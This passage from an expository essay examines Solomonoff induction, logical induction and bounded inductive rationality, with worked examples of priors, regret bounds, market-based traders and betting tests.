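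They argue that "hypothesis", "model" and "environment" all express the same concept, because any complete hypothesis gives a probability to every possible string of observations. A program that endlessly repeats 110 then counts as a semimeasure that gives probability 1 to each string that its output begins with and 0 to all others.

### Why the two versions give the same predictors

Feeding random bits into a universal machine seems quite different from averaging probability forecasts. Mathematicians had long known that each method gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. Wood and colleagues proved that the two methods define exactly the same class of predictors:

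1. Every program for a universal machine U consists of a code word for some machine T and a program for T. The sum that defines M(x) can therefore be grouped by code word. Each group adds up to 2^(−length of the code word) × λ_T(x).
2. Every semicomputable semimeasure is λ_T for some monotone machine T. (The empty string needs separate treatment, because a machine's output always begins with it.) The grouped sum is therefore a mixture of all of them, with weights set by the lengths of the code words.
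3. In the other direction, anyone who starts with a mixture can build a universal machine for it. They give each machine T enough code words for their total probability to equal the weight of λ_T in the mixture.

*A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) showed that the random input doesn't have to come from a fair coin either. Any computable measure will do if it gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. If the input comes from a coin with a θ of 2/3, the toy program 1110110, which has five 1s and two 0s, has probability 32/2,187, or about 0.015, instead of 1/128. Changing the coin changes the predictions on any one machine, but varying the universal machine still gives the same class of predictors. The machine has to be compatible with the coin, so that none of its code words has probability 0. Sterkenburg calls the combined result a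 representation theorem because it gives several descriptions of the same objects.

The theorem is about predictions and doesn't fix the probabilities of hypotheses, so two people can agree on the probability of every record and still disagree about how probable a hypothesis is. Suppose the list contains "θ is 1/3", "θ is 2/3", and a semimeasure that is the equal-weight average of the two. Moving a little prior weight from the average to the first two, in equal parts, changes no prediction but raises the prior probability of "θ is 2/3".

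### What "or" and "not" do to programs

Calculating the probability of every statement from its length leads to a contradiction. Let X be the toy program 1110110, with a weight of 1/128, and let Y be the program 101, which prints 1 for ever and has a weight of 1/8. The text of "X or Y" would have to include both programs, so it would have at least ten bits and a weight of at most 1/1,024. But "X or Y" can't be less probable than Y.

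"X or Y" is a set of two programs. Treating it as a single program is a mistake, because X prints a 0 in third place and Y prints a 1, so "X or Y" has no definite output. Only a single program has a weight that depends on its length. The probability of the set is the sum of the two programs' weights, 17/128. In the Bayesian sense, the set is an event in a sample space whose outcomes are the possible input tapes.

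A program could use an additional input bit to decide whether to run X or Y. In the probabilistic version, it would be a valid hypothesis with its own weight. But it would mean that a fair coin toss had decided between the two outputs, and the statement "X or Y" does not imply that.

"Not X" contains every input except those that begin with X. Some of these begin with 1111110110110, a longer program whose block is 110110. This program prints the same endless sequence as X, so "not X" is consistent with "110 repeats for ever". The prior probability of that sequence is the sum of the weights of all the programs that print it, which is 1/126, whereas the weight of X alone is 1/128. If X and the longer program are treated as rival hypotheses, the odds between them stay at 64 to 1, because no data can distinguish them.

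Rathmanner and Hutter call a hypothesis "complete" only if it determines a single distribution. They treat "all ravens are black" as a partial hypothesis, the set of all environments that contain no ravens of another colour. "Every third bit is 0" is also a partial hypothesis. The prior of a partial hypothesis is the sum of its members' weights, and it has no likelihood until one is defined by averaging over those members.

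Solomonoff induction works well for general claims. A Bayesian with a flat density over θ gives "θ equals 1" a probability of 0 and can't become convinced that all ravens are black. Rathmanner and Hutter give every computable value of θ a positive prior. They show that if the observations come from any computable process that never produces a raven of another colour, the probability that none will ever appear tends to 1. The proof doesn't require the observations to be independent.

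### A claim about the world or a way of predicting

A hypothesis that gives each next bit a probability can describe how the data arise, or it can just be a forecasting method. The formula for the mixture is the same in both cases. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, treats these as two perspectives on Solomonoff's theory, and they need different defences.

If the hypotheses describe possible sources of the data, the weights are degrees of belief, and the mixture works if one of the hypotheses is true. When the data come from a computable measure, its predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Rathmanner and Hutter think the assumption of a computable measure is very weak, because every physical system we know of is computable. Sterkenburg thinks such a claim about nature is hard to evaluate. The statistician Mark Schervish once joked that, as far as he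 knew, the limits on what statisticians can compute did not apply to nature.

Those limits do apply to people who design prediction methods, so Sterkenburg considers a second defence. The hypotheses are now a pool of predictors, and each one's weight determines how much it counts in the mixture. After every bit, one multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to the bit, then rescales the weights. This is the arithmetic of Bayes' theorem, but nobody has to believe that any predictor is true. The mixture only has to do nearly as well as the best of them. Sterkenburg compares this to the defence of induction by Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, but tried to show that it will succeed if any method can.

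#### The regret bound

Let a predictor's loss on a bit be −log₂ of the probability it gave to that bit. The loss is 0 bits if the probability was 1, 1 bit if it was 1/2, and 2 bits if it was 1/4. The probabilities of successive bits multiply, so their losses add, and the total loss on a record x is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to all of x. The mixture's regret relative to a predictor is the mixture's total loss minus that predictor's.

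The mixture is a sum that includes wᵢνᵢ(x), and none of its terms is negative, so ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x). Taking logarithms gives

regret relative to predictor i ≤ −log₂ wᵢ.

The program 1110110 has a weight of 2^(−7), so the toy machine's loss can never exceed that program's by more than seven bits. This holds for records of any length, even if the data come from no computable source.

| Total loss, in bits | After twelve bits | After the thirteenth |
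|---|---|---|
| The program 1110110 | 0 | infinite |
| Toy machine | 6.98 | 26 |
| Toy machine with exceptions | 7.86 | 14.97 |
| Always 1/2 | 12 | 13 |

After the twelve bits, the toy machine has nearly reached its limit of seven. The thirteenth bit adds another nineteen to its loss, which is now far greater than that of a forecaster who always gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each. The bound allows this because that forecaster isn't in the toy machine's pool. A universal machine's pool contains every computable predictor, including this forecaster.

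Rathmanner and Hutter's strongest results limit the predictor's total error. The error on each bit is the amount by which the correct bit's probability falls short of 1. If the data follow a fixed computable sequence, these errors have a finite sum, even over an infinite future. For a weight of 2^(−7), the sum is at most 7 × ln 2, about 4.9, so the predictor can't keep making large errors. They also consider a sequence that repeats one complicated picture of a million bits. The general bound on the total error is enormous, but after one copy of the picture a better bound applies, and little further error remains.

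Solomonoff induction can also learn to predict coins whose θ no computer can calculate. The rule (n + 1)/(t + 2), which Carnap studied, learns any θ. Because the rule is a simple program, the universal predictor's total loss exceeds the rule's by at most a constant, whatever θ is.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

A mixture of all computable predictors would seem to be the ideal method, because it includes every method that anyone could actually run, but the mixture itself cannot be run. This follows from an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of the argument.

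No computable predictor learns every computable sequence. Given any predictor that a computer can run, a program can calculate the probabilities it assigns to the first bit and output a bit to which it assigns at most 1/2. The program then does the same for each later bit, given the bits before it. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never assigns the next bit a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the sequence.

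The construction, applied to the rule (n + 1)/(t + 2) with ties settled in favour of 1, produces the endless sequence 101010... The alternation is easy to notice, but the rule loses at least one bit at every step.

Solomonoff knew that a mixture of all computable measures can't itself be computable, because it learns every computable sequence. Levin enlarged the class to semicomputable semimeasures and obtained a mixture that belongs to its own class. This is the main reason for using semimeasures. Some writers have interpreted the probability that semimeasures lose as the chance that the data, or even the universe, will end. Sterkenburg replies that a theory meant to handle any data could encode such an ending in the bits.

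Levin's mixture still doesn't give usable predictions. The probability it gives to a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x). A computer can approximate both numbers from below, but as the approximations rise, their ratio may go up or down. Sterkenburg shows that no computer can approximate the ratio itself from below. If one could, a program could write 1s until the approximated probability of another 1 exceeded 1/2, then write a 0, and repeat this forever. The approximation would always exceed 1/2 eventually, because the predictor learns that an unbroken run of 1s will continue. The program's output would therefore be a computable sequence on which the predictor repeatedly gives the wrong bit a probability above 1/2, although it is supposed to learn all such sequences.

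In practice, a forecaster has to stop calculating at some point and announce a number. If a program determines when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could determine that, people can't follow the procedure by calculation.

Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's predictor is neither universal nor computable, so it can't be defended as the best compromise between the two. If one gives up computability altogether, the plain mixture of computable measures is also universally reliable, and it doesn't need semimeasures.

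### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. The one-bit program 0 prints nothing on the original toy machine. Suppose an engineer changes the machine so that this program prints the thirteen bits 1101101101100 over and over, while every other program works as before. The probability of a 0 in thirteenth place, after the twelve-bit record, rises from 1.9 in a million to 0.984.

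The engineer can make the same change to a universal machine by putting a 1 in front of every old program and using 0 for the thirteen-bit pattern. The new machine can still imitate every other machine, so it is universal too.

The usual reply is the invariance theorem. If one universal machine can imitate another with a code word of c bits, its programs need be at most c bits longer than the other's. It therefore gives every string at least 2^(−c) times the probability that the other machine gives it. As the data grow, c stays the same, so the average difference per bit shrinks towards zero. But a c of 20 allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of about a million, which is far too much for a record of thirteen bits. Sterkenburg points out that if one fixes the record before choosing the two machines, the ratio between the probabilities they give it can be anything.

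If the data come from a computable source, the predictors for any two universal machines almost certainly agree in the end, because both approach the true probabilities. But Sterkenburg proves in *Universal Prediction* that for any two of these predictors, there is some sequence on which their predictions never converge. The philosopher Sven Neth also poses a dilemma for defenders of the theory. The agreement holds for the ideal predictors, which can't be computed, while two computable approximations need not agree even in the long run.

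Rathmanner and Hutter describe their prior as "completely objective". That description is too strong, since a subjective Bayesian could get nearly any opinion about the thirteenth bit by choosing a suitable machine. Sterkenburg concludes that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a Bayesian prior.

### Occam's razor

Solomonoff's predictor assigns more probability to strings that short programs can produce, and many writers have taken its success as support for Occam's razor. Rathmanner and Hutter find it striking that they started from indifference between programs of equal length and arrived at a preference for simple data, and they consider this a fundamental justification of the razor.

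Sterkenburg's theorem about biased coins weakens that argument. Random inputs that give programs of equal length unequal probabilities produce the same class of predictors, so the class requires neither indifference nor the rule of 2 to the minus length. Rathmanner and Hutter also state that the shortest program for a string contributes nearly all of the string's probability. This is true of the twelve-bit record on the toy machine, where the program 1110110 contributes 98%. But Sterkenburg notes that, in general, the length of the shortest program doesn't determine M(x), even up to a constant factor.

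His main objection is that simplicity plays no part in the proof that the method works. The proof needs only dominance, which means that for each rival, the predictor gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability the rival gives it. Wood and colleagues found that the dominant semimeasures form a larger class than Solomonoff's. Every predictor in Solomonoff's class loses some probability after every string, because some program prints that string and then stops. Wood and colleagues constructed a dominant semimeasure that loses none at the first bit, so it is outside the class, but the proof that predictions converge still applies to it.

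A defender could reply that dominance itself requires some preference for simplicity, because infinitely many positive weights can't add up to 1 unless they shrink towards zero. Hypotheses far down the list must therefore have little weight, and these also take longest to specify. This is correct, but it is true of any prior that gives every hypothesis on an infinite list a positive weight, whatever the list's order. It gives no reason to put the hypotheses that people find simple near the top.

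Solomonoff suggested that his theory could serve as a gold standard for practical methods, and Rathmanner and Hutter agree. A researcher can limit how many programs to try and how long each one runs, then raise these limits as computers improve. As the limits increase without bound, the approximations converge to the ideal predictor.

Sterkenburg doubts that this gives researchers much guidance. Any computable prediction method counts as an early approximation on some universal machine, because a machine can be built to run that method first. Every approximation also lacks the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. The only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether it took so much mathematics to arrive at that. Anyone approximating Solomonoff's prediction for the thirteenth bit has to choose a machine and a time limit first, and that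 choice can make a 0 nearly certain or nearly impossible.

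## Sentences and traders, in logical induction

A person can know exactly which program produces a sequence and still be unsure of a later bit, because the program takes too long to run. Suppose f is a known program whose output begins with 110110110110 and whose later bits take a very long time to compute. The program determines bit 3,000, and anyone can make progress on working it out by thinking or running a computer, but nobody can learn it by observing the world. Garrabrant and colleagues call this logical uncertainty, as opposed to empirical uncertainty about something like an unseen coin toss.

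### Logical omniscience

The laws of probability rule out logical uncertainty. If A implies B, a coherent person can't give A a higher probability than B. In logic, any statement implies a provable one. So if bit 3,000 of f is 0, "1 + 1 = 2" implies "bit 3,000 of f is 0", and a coherent Bayesian must be as sure of the bit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Such a person knows every theorem, which is called logical omniscience. The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950.

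The Dutch book argument sets the same impossible standard. Suppose a woman gives "bit 3,000 of f is 1" a probability of 0.5, and a bookmaker who has run f for longer knows that the bit is 0. He can sell her a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and logic alone guarantees that she will lose her money. She loses because he has done more computation, which hardly shows that she is irrational.

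Garrabrant and colleagues therefore weaken the standard. They consider only efficient betting strategies and allow a reasoner to lose a limited amount of money.

### The market and its traders

*Logical Induction* makes this precise by defining a deductive process, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁, D₂, D₃, …, each containing the one before. In the paper's main example, Dₙ contains every theorem that can be proved in at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Dₙ represents what mathematicians have proved by day n.

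A market is a computable rule that gives each sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 on each day n. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. The prices on a particular day don't have to obey the laws of probability.

A world labels every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. Before the deductive process has determined bit 3,000 of f, the bit is 0 in some plausible worlds and 1 in others. Some plausible worlds may even make both "bit 3,000 is 0" and "bit 3,000 is 1" true, until Dₙ contains a sentence that rules this out. The plausible worlds therefore resemble the outcomes in a sample space, except that some of them are impossible.

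A trader is a program that produces a strategy for each day. The strategy sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at any given prices. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to produce the strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n².

A trader's holdings, including the cash it has spent or received, have a value in each plausible world. The trader exploits the market if these values, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, are bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficient trader exploits it.

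For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always $0.50 and a trader buys one share a day. Once the sentence is in Dₙ, every share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, so the trader gains $0.50 a day.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 0.20 and ten of ψ at 0.30 spends $5. After the proof of "φ or ψ", its shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

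The number of shares in a strategy has to change continuously with the prices, because some sentences are about the market itself. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ is below 0.50". At any price below 0.50, χ is true and its shares are underpriced, while at any other price χ is false and its shares are overpriced. If traders could buy at every price below 0.50 and sell at every other price, no price would balance their orders. A continuous strategy that changes from buying to selling has to trade zero shares at some price in between.

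### A trader that bets on every third bit

Let φₙ be the sentence "bit 3n of f is 0". On day n, a simple trader could buy one share of φₙ if the price is at most 0.80, less than one share if it is between 0.80 and 0.90, and nothing if it is 0.90 or more.

| Price of φₙ | Shares bought | Gain if the bit is 0 | Loss if the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
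| 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.425 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a price of 0.60, the trader would earn $1.60 from the four 0s at positions 3, 6, 9 and 12 of the record. An unexpected 0 at position 13 would not affect its gains, because it bets only on every third bit. A 1 at position 15 would reduce its gains to $1.00, and it would go on trading as before. Either surprise would rule out the program "write 110 over and over". A trader that bet on that pattern at every position, at the same price, would have $4.80 after twelve bits and $4.20 after the thirteenth.

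Suppose that bit 3n of f is 0 for every n, and that the price of φₙ on day n is always 0.60. The trader does not necessarily exploit the market, even though it appears to make 40 cents a day. Suppose the deductive process doesn't reach bit 3n until day 10n. By day 1,000 the trader has bought 1,000 shares, of which 100 have paid off, for a gain of $40. It has spent $540 on the other 900, which are all worthless in some plausible world. In that world the trader has lost $500, and this possible loss keeps growing.

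Another trader avoids the problem by buying one share and waiting for the deductive process to settle that bit before buying another. It buys φ₁ on day 1, φ₁₀ on day 10, φ₁₀₀ on day 100 and so on. It never has more than 60 cents at risk, and its gains have no upper limit, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor's prices therefore can't stay at 0.60. Traders with limits closer to 1 can exploit any price that stays below 1 by a fixed amount, so the price of φₙ on day n has to approach 1.

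The patient trader is slow, completing only six purchases and making $2.40 by day 1,000,000. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose such traders to make the proofs easy, and that a cleverer one could exploit the market faster. But the criterion only rules out unlimited gains, so it would allow a price of 0.60 for the first million days.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one out of three subroutines, called MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

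MarketMaker sets prices that prevent a single known trader from making a profit. It uses a function that takes a list of prices and adds to each one the number of shares that the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell. Any result above 1 becomes 1, and any result below 0 becomes 0. For a single sentence, if p is the price and s(p) the number of shares bought, the new price is

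max(0, min(1, p + s(p))).

Adding shares to prices has no economic meaning, but it gives a continuous function whose values are again prices between 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, such a function leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys a sentence only if its price is 1 and sells one only if its price is 0, and neither trade can make money in any world.

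For the trader that bets on every third bit, a price of 0.60 becomes min(1, 1.60) = 1, and a price of 0.85 also becomes 1. Prices of 0.90 or higher don't change, because the trader would buy nothing. A computer can't always find a fixed point exactly, so MarketMaker searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. Over all days, the gains add up to at most $1.

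With only this trader in the market, MarketMaker would price φₙ at about 0.90 or more from the first day, before anyone knew whether the pattern would continue. Learning from evidence requires several traders with limited money.

Suppose a second trader bets that the bit will be 1. It sells one share of φₙ at any price from 0.20 upwards, and none at 0.10 or below. If both traders carry equal weight, their orders balance at any price from 0.20 to 0.80. If the first trader has twice the weight, the orders balance at 0.85, where it buys only half its usual amount. If the second trader has twice the weight, they balance at 0.15. If the bits keep coming out as 0, the second trader loses money until it has none left, and the price moves to 0.90 or above.

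Budgeter enforces the limits. Given a trader and a budget b, it shrinks the trader's orders whenever they could lose more than the remaining budget in some plausible world. If the trader's original orders would already have lost b dollars or more in some plausible world, Budgeter cancels all the trader's later trades.

With a budget of $1, a trader that buys a share for $0.60 on day 1 has $0.40 left to risk. If it tries to buy another at the same price on day 2, before the first bit is known, Budgeter reduces the order to two-thirds of a share. From day 3 the trader can make no more trades, even if both bits turn out to be 0. Versions of the same trader with budgets of $2, $3 and so on can keep trading for longer.

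TradingFirm combines all efficient traders into one trader, adding more of them each day. It includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget and gives each copy a weight. The weights must shrink fast enough to keep the firm's total possible loss finite. For example, giving the kth trader with a budget of $b a weight of 2^(−k−b) limits the firm's total loss to $2.

If some efficient trader could exploit the market, so could the same trader with a large enough budget. The firm makes that trader's trades on a smaller scale, and its other trades can lose only a limited amount, so the firm would exploit the market too. But MarketMaker sets prices at which the firm's total gain can't exceed $1. So no efficient trader can exploit the market, and a computer can calculate every step.

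### What a logical inductor learns

Many other results have the same kind of proof, which shows that if the prices lacked some desirable property, an efficient trader could exploit them. For example, the price of each sentence converges to a limit, because otherwise a trader could keep buying the sentence when its price was low and selling it when its price was high.

The limiting prices, written P∞, form a probability measure on the set of worlds consistent with the axioms. In the limit, then, a sentence is an event in the Bayesian sense, the set of those worlds in which it is true.

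More surprisingly, if an efficient program can write out a sequence of provable sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1, however long its proof is. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who, after checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's claims, could believe new ones long before he could prove them. Writing "bit 3n of f is 0" takes little time even if running f takes centuries, so a logical inductor can learn the pattern faster than a computer can produce the bits.

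If a sequence of sentences has no pattern that an efficient method can detect, their prices approach the frequency with which they are true. For instance, the price of "this digit of π is a 7" approaches 0.10 for remote digits, assuming no efficient method can predict them. If two-thirds of f's later bits were 1, in no detectable order, the price of "bit n of f is 1" on day n would approach 2/3. The prices of "bit n is 0" and "bit n is 1" also come to add up to 1 before anyone knows the bit.

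#### Extreme prices and general claims

In Bayesian inference, a hypothesis with probability 0 stays at 0 whatever evidence arrives, but a logical inductor may give a sentence a price of 0 on one day and 0.50 on the next. If every price were changed to 0 on day 23, the market would still satisfy the logical induction criterion, because a finite number of bad days costs only a finite amount of money.

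The limiting price is 0 only for sentences that the axioms disprove, and 1 only for those they prove. If the price of a sentence that the axioms don't disprove fell towards 0, a trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on one share when the price fell below 0.50, 25 cents on another when it fell below 0.25, and so on. It would buy an unlimited number of shares for a total of $1. Since there is always a plausible world in which the sentence is true, the trader's possible gains would have no limit.

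Suppose "every third bit of f is 0" is true but the axioms can't prove it, although they prove each of its instances. The prices of the instances φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … promptly approach 1, but the price of the general claim therefore stays below 1 even in the limit. In Solomonoff induction, by contrast, the probability that no counterexample will ever appear can tend to 1. The philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed that belief in a general claim should approach certainty as someone sees all its instances. Garrabrant and colleagues report that no computable method can satisfy this condition and also have coherent probabilities in the limit.

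#### Empirical data and the universal semimeasure

A logical inductor can also make predictions about data. Add new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … to the language, and let the axioms say nothing about them. "b₁ and b₂ and not b₃" can then represent the record 110. Writing P∞(x) for the limiting price of the sentence that represents a record x, and M(x) for the probability that a universal monotone machine gives to x, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

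P∞(x) > C × M(x)

for some positive constant C and every finite record x. On any record, the total loss of P∞, in bits, therefore exceeds that of Solomonoff's predictor by less than −log₂ C. The reverse is not true. For any constant, however small, there is some record to which P∞ gives a far higher probability than M does. The reason is that P∞ gives a positive probability to whole theories such as Peano arithmetic, and M does not.

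This doesn't contradict Putnam's argument that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, because a computer can calculate the prices for any given day but not their limit, P∞. The theorem also doesn't determine a probability for the thirteenth bit of the record, which depends on C and on the particular inductor.

#### Slow convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing time inefficiently and has no way to prioritize the questions that matter to its user.

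A more basic difficulty is that nearly all the guarantees concern what eventually happens. No program can calculate, for every sentence, a day after which its price will stay within 0.1 of its limit. If one could, a computer could wait until then and sort every sentence by whether its price was above 0.50. This would put all provable sentences in one group and all disprovable ones in the other, which logicians have shown no program can do for arithmetic. Faster versions of the algorithm can't remove this limitation, although they might learn particular kinds of pattern quickly.

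The criterion's guarantees hold only in the limit, so the criterion alone is little help in judging how far to trust today's price of "bit 3,000 of f is 0". Such results are common in statistics and learning theory, and proving that these guarantees can be met at all was an achievement.

### Is the hypothesis a sentence or a trader?

Most people would call the sentence "Bit 3,000 of f is 0" a hypothesis. It is true or false, has a probability, and can be used to form other sentences with "and", "or" and "not".

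But on any given day a sentence is more specific than an event. All provable sentences correspond to the same event, the set of all consistent worlds, and a Bayesian event has only one probability however it is described. Logical induction allows logical uncertainty because it assigns prices to the sentences themselves. Before anyone has found the proofs, "1 + 1 = 2" may have a price of 0.99 and a difficult theorem a price of 0.30. Even φ and "not not φ" may have different prices.

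Traders are programs. Unlike the programs in Solomonoff induction, they have no probabilities, and a trader that makes a wrong prediction loses money but stays on the list of traders.

Traders resemble scientific theories in some respects. Scientists don't start with every possible theory, and TradingFirm likewise includes more traders each day. Traders can specialize, just as two theories about different subjects can both be right. Scientists give more credit for correct predictions that few people expected, and a trader earns more from a true sentence when its price is low. Buying at 0.60 earns 40 cents, while buying at 0.99 earns only one cent. A trader can't profit from a fact that the prices already reflect, just as many scientists are unimpressed by a theory that fits only old data.

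Garrabrant and colleagues describe another trader that, like the one that buys "A or B" and sells A, takes no position on the facts. It compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", then buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one. If φ costs 0.40 and "not not φ" costs 0.50, it buys a tenth of a share of φ and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ", making one cent whether φ is true or false. The trader used to prove that prices converge also takes no position on whether a sentence is true. It buys the sentence at a low price and sells it at a higher one. Much of the theory depends on such traders.

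A trader's wealth is also a poor substitute for a posterior probability. The construction works for any computable list of the efficient traders and for many sets of weights, so a trader's initial effect on the price depends on an almost arbitrary choice. A Bayesian prior can be arbitrary as well, but successful predictions automatically raise a hypothesis's posterior. Budgeter can reduce a trader's orders but never increases them, so the trader that bets on every third bit will buy at most one share even after earning $1,000, unless it is programmed to buy more.

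A trader's profit depends on how far prices are from the truth, so it doesn't measure truth directly. A trader that buys only true sentences earns almost nothing if their prices are already close to 1.

### A trader as a test of the prices

A trader's profits can count as evidence against the prices, and for bets on successive bits this interpretation has an exact mathematical form. Suppose a forecaster uses a probability measure P to announce the probability p that the next bit is 1, where 0 < p < 1, and sells tickets at the corresponding prices. A trader starts with $1 and may not borrow, so its wealth never falls below 0.

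1. Suppose the trader's bet will multiply its wealth by a if the next bit is 1 and by b if it is 0. At the forecaster's prices the bet has an average gain of nothing, so pa + (1 − p)b = 1.
2. Let q = pa. Then 1 − q = (1 − p)b. Since neither a nor b is negative, q lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability that the next bit is 1.
3. The bet multiplies the trader's wealth by q/p if the bit is 1 and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it is 0. In both cases this is the probability that q gives to the actual bit, divided by the probability the forecaster gave it.

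Doing this for every bit gives a second probability measure Q. The probabilities of successive bits multiply, so after any record

wealth = Q(record) / P(record).

Every strategy without borrowing corresponds to such a Q, and every such Q gives a strategy. (If the trader loses everything, the later values of q are arbitrary.) The trader's wealth is a likelihood ratio, and therefore an e-value against P. The statistician Glenn Shafer has developed this approach under the name "testing by betting".

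Against a forecaster who always says 1/2, the twelve-bit record gives these results:

| Measure Q behind the bets | Wealth after twelve bits | After the thirteenth |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 2/3 | $1.97 | $1.32 |
| 110 repeats for ever | $4,096 | $0 |
| Each bit follows the pattern with probability 0.99 | $3,631 | $73 |

The first row repeats the likelihood ratios from classical statistics. The second row is for a trader that stakes all its money on every bit, so it loses everything at the first exception.

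Q is often not what the trader believes. Take a trader that starts with $1 and always buys one share of "the next third bit is 0" at 0.60. Its first success would raise its wealth from $1 to $1.40, so the formula gives a 0 an implied probability of 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84. After four successes it has $2.60, and another would bring it to $3.00, so the implied probability is now 0.6 × 3.0/2.6, or 0.69. The trader's program hasn't changed, and the evidence for the pattern is stronger. The implied probability has fallen only because one share is now a smaller part of the trader's wealth.

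#### Why the formula fails for sentences

The formula requires the prices to come from a single probability measure P, but a logical inductor's prices are only sure to do so in the limit. Before then, the trader that compares φ with "not not φ" can gain money whatever happens. No measure Q could produce a guaranteed gain, because the probabilities that Q and P give to the possible records both add up to 1, so Q can't give every record a higher probability than P does.

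The formula also requires a record of how each bet turned out. When the bets are on bits, everyone learns the outcome of one bet before making the next. In logical induction, the deductive process may never prove or disprove a sentence, in which case a trader's shares in it are worth $1 in some plausible worlds and nothing in others. Prices can also change because someone has done more computing, without any new observation. A trader can buy shares in a sentence at $0.30 and sell them at $0.50 before anyone knows whether the sentence is true.

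A trader can still be a test in these cases, though there is no rival measure Q behind it. Profits from trading φ and "not not φ" are evidence that the prices are faulty, even if they are not evidence about φ. The logical induction criterion then means that no efficient test ever produces unlimited evidence against the prices. Unlike the comparison with scientific theories, this interpretation covers traders that don't represent any view of the facts. It also allows the word "hypothesis" to be used for sentences, or for the prices that the traders test.

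### Programs that make promises

A related theory does use the word "hypothesis" for programs that compete for money. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider an agent that faces a series of decisions. Each time, it chooses one of a finite number of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1, but it never learns what reward the other options would have given.

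A hypothesis is a rule that, for each decision, recommends an option and promises a reward. The promise is a number that the agent can compare with the reward it receives. The agent also produces an option and an estimated reward for each decision, so the agent and the hypotheses have the same type.

Oesterheld and colleagues define a boundedly rational inductive agent by two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. These tests must go badly enough that the sum of reward minus promise over them goes to minus infinity along the occasions on which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

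Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a certain 60 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if the next third bit of f is 0, and receives its reward before the next decision. One hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises a reward of 0.95. Each success adds 0.05 to its record and each failure subtracts 0.95, so nineteen successes offset one failure.

If the pattern always holds, this record never falls, and the agent may reject the hypothesis only a finite number of times. From some point on, the agent's own estimate must be at least 0.95. Since its estimates can't be too high on average, it must also earn at least 0.95 on average, which it can do only by choosing the ticket at least 87.5% of the time. Hypotheses that promise 0.99 or 0.999 push this share towards 100%. If the pattern fails in more than one in twenty tests, the first hypothesis's record can fall without limit, and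 the agent may then reject it.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction for each decision. Every hypothesis bids its promise, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and receives the reward. The hypotheses also get allowances. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so even one with a terrible record can eventually bid again. A hypothesis without money has no influence, and a successful one can bid more, up to its promise. Wealth therefore matters more here than in Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm.

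The word "hypothesis" also fits these programs better than it fits traders, because each program comes with a claim that can be false. The claim is that following the program's advice will bring at least the promised reward on average. A promise of 0.5 is therefore as good for an option whose reward alternates between 0 and 1 as for one whose reward is always 0.5. The claim applies only if the agent takes the advice, which allows the theory to handle cases where the agent's choice affects the facts.

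In one such case, an option pays 1/2 for certain, and another pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always chose the best option would contradict itself. If it chose the certain option, it would know that the other was worth 1 and choose that instead, but then the other option would be worth 0. A hypothesis that recommends the certain option and predicts a payoff of 1/2 is always correct. The agent therefore learns to earn 1/2, without having to know what the option it didn't choose would have paid.

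An agent of this kind needs more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the hypotheses include every rule that a computer can calculate within some time limit, the agent can't stay within that limit, provided that it keeps facing real choices and estimating rewards below 1. The auction needs only slightly more time than the limit allows. As in logical induction, all the guarantees concern the long run. The two conditions don't require the agent's estimates to be coherent with one another, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether they could strengthen the conditions to ensure this.

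## Hypotheses that say nothing about part of the data

Most scientific hypotheses are partial, with consequences for some observations and none for others. For example, half of any sample of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, decays in about twelve years. The law of conservation of energy limits how much energy each decay can release, but it is compatible with any half-life. Physicists don't count this against the law.

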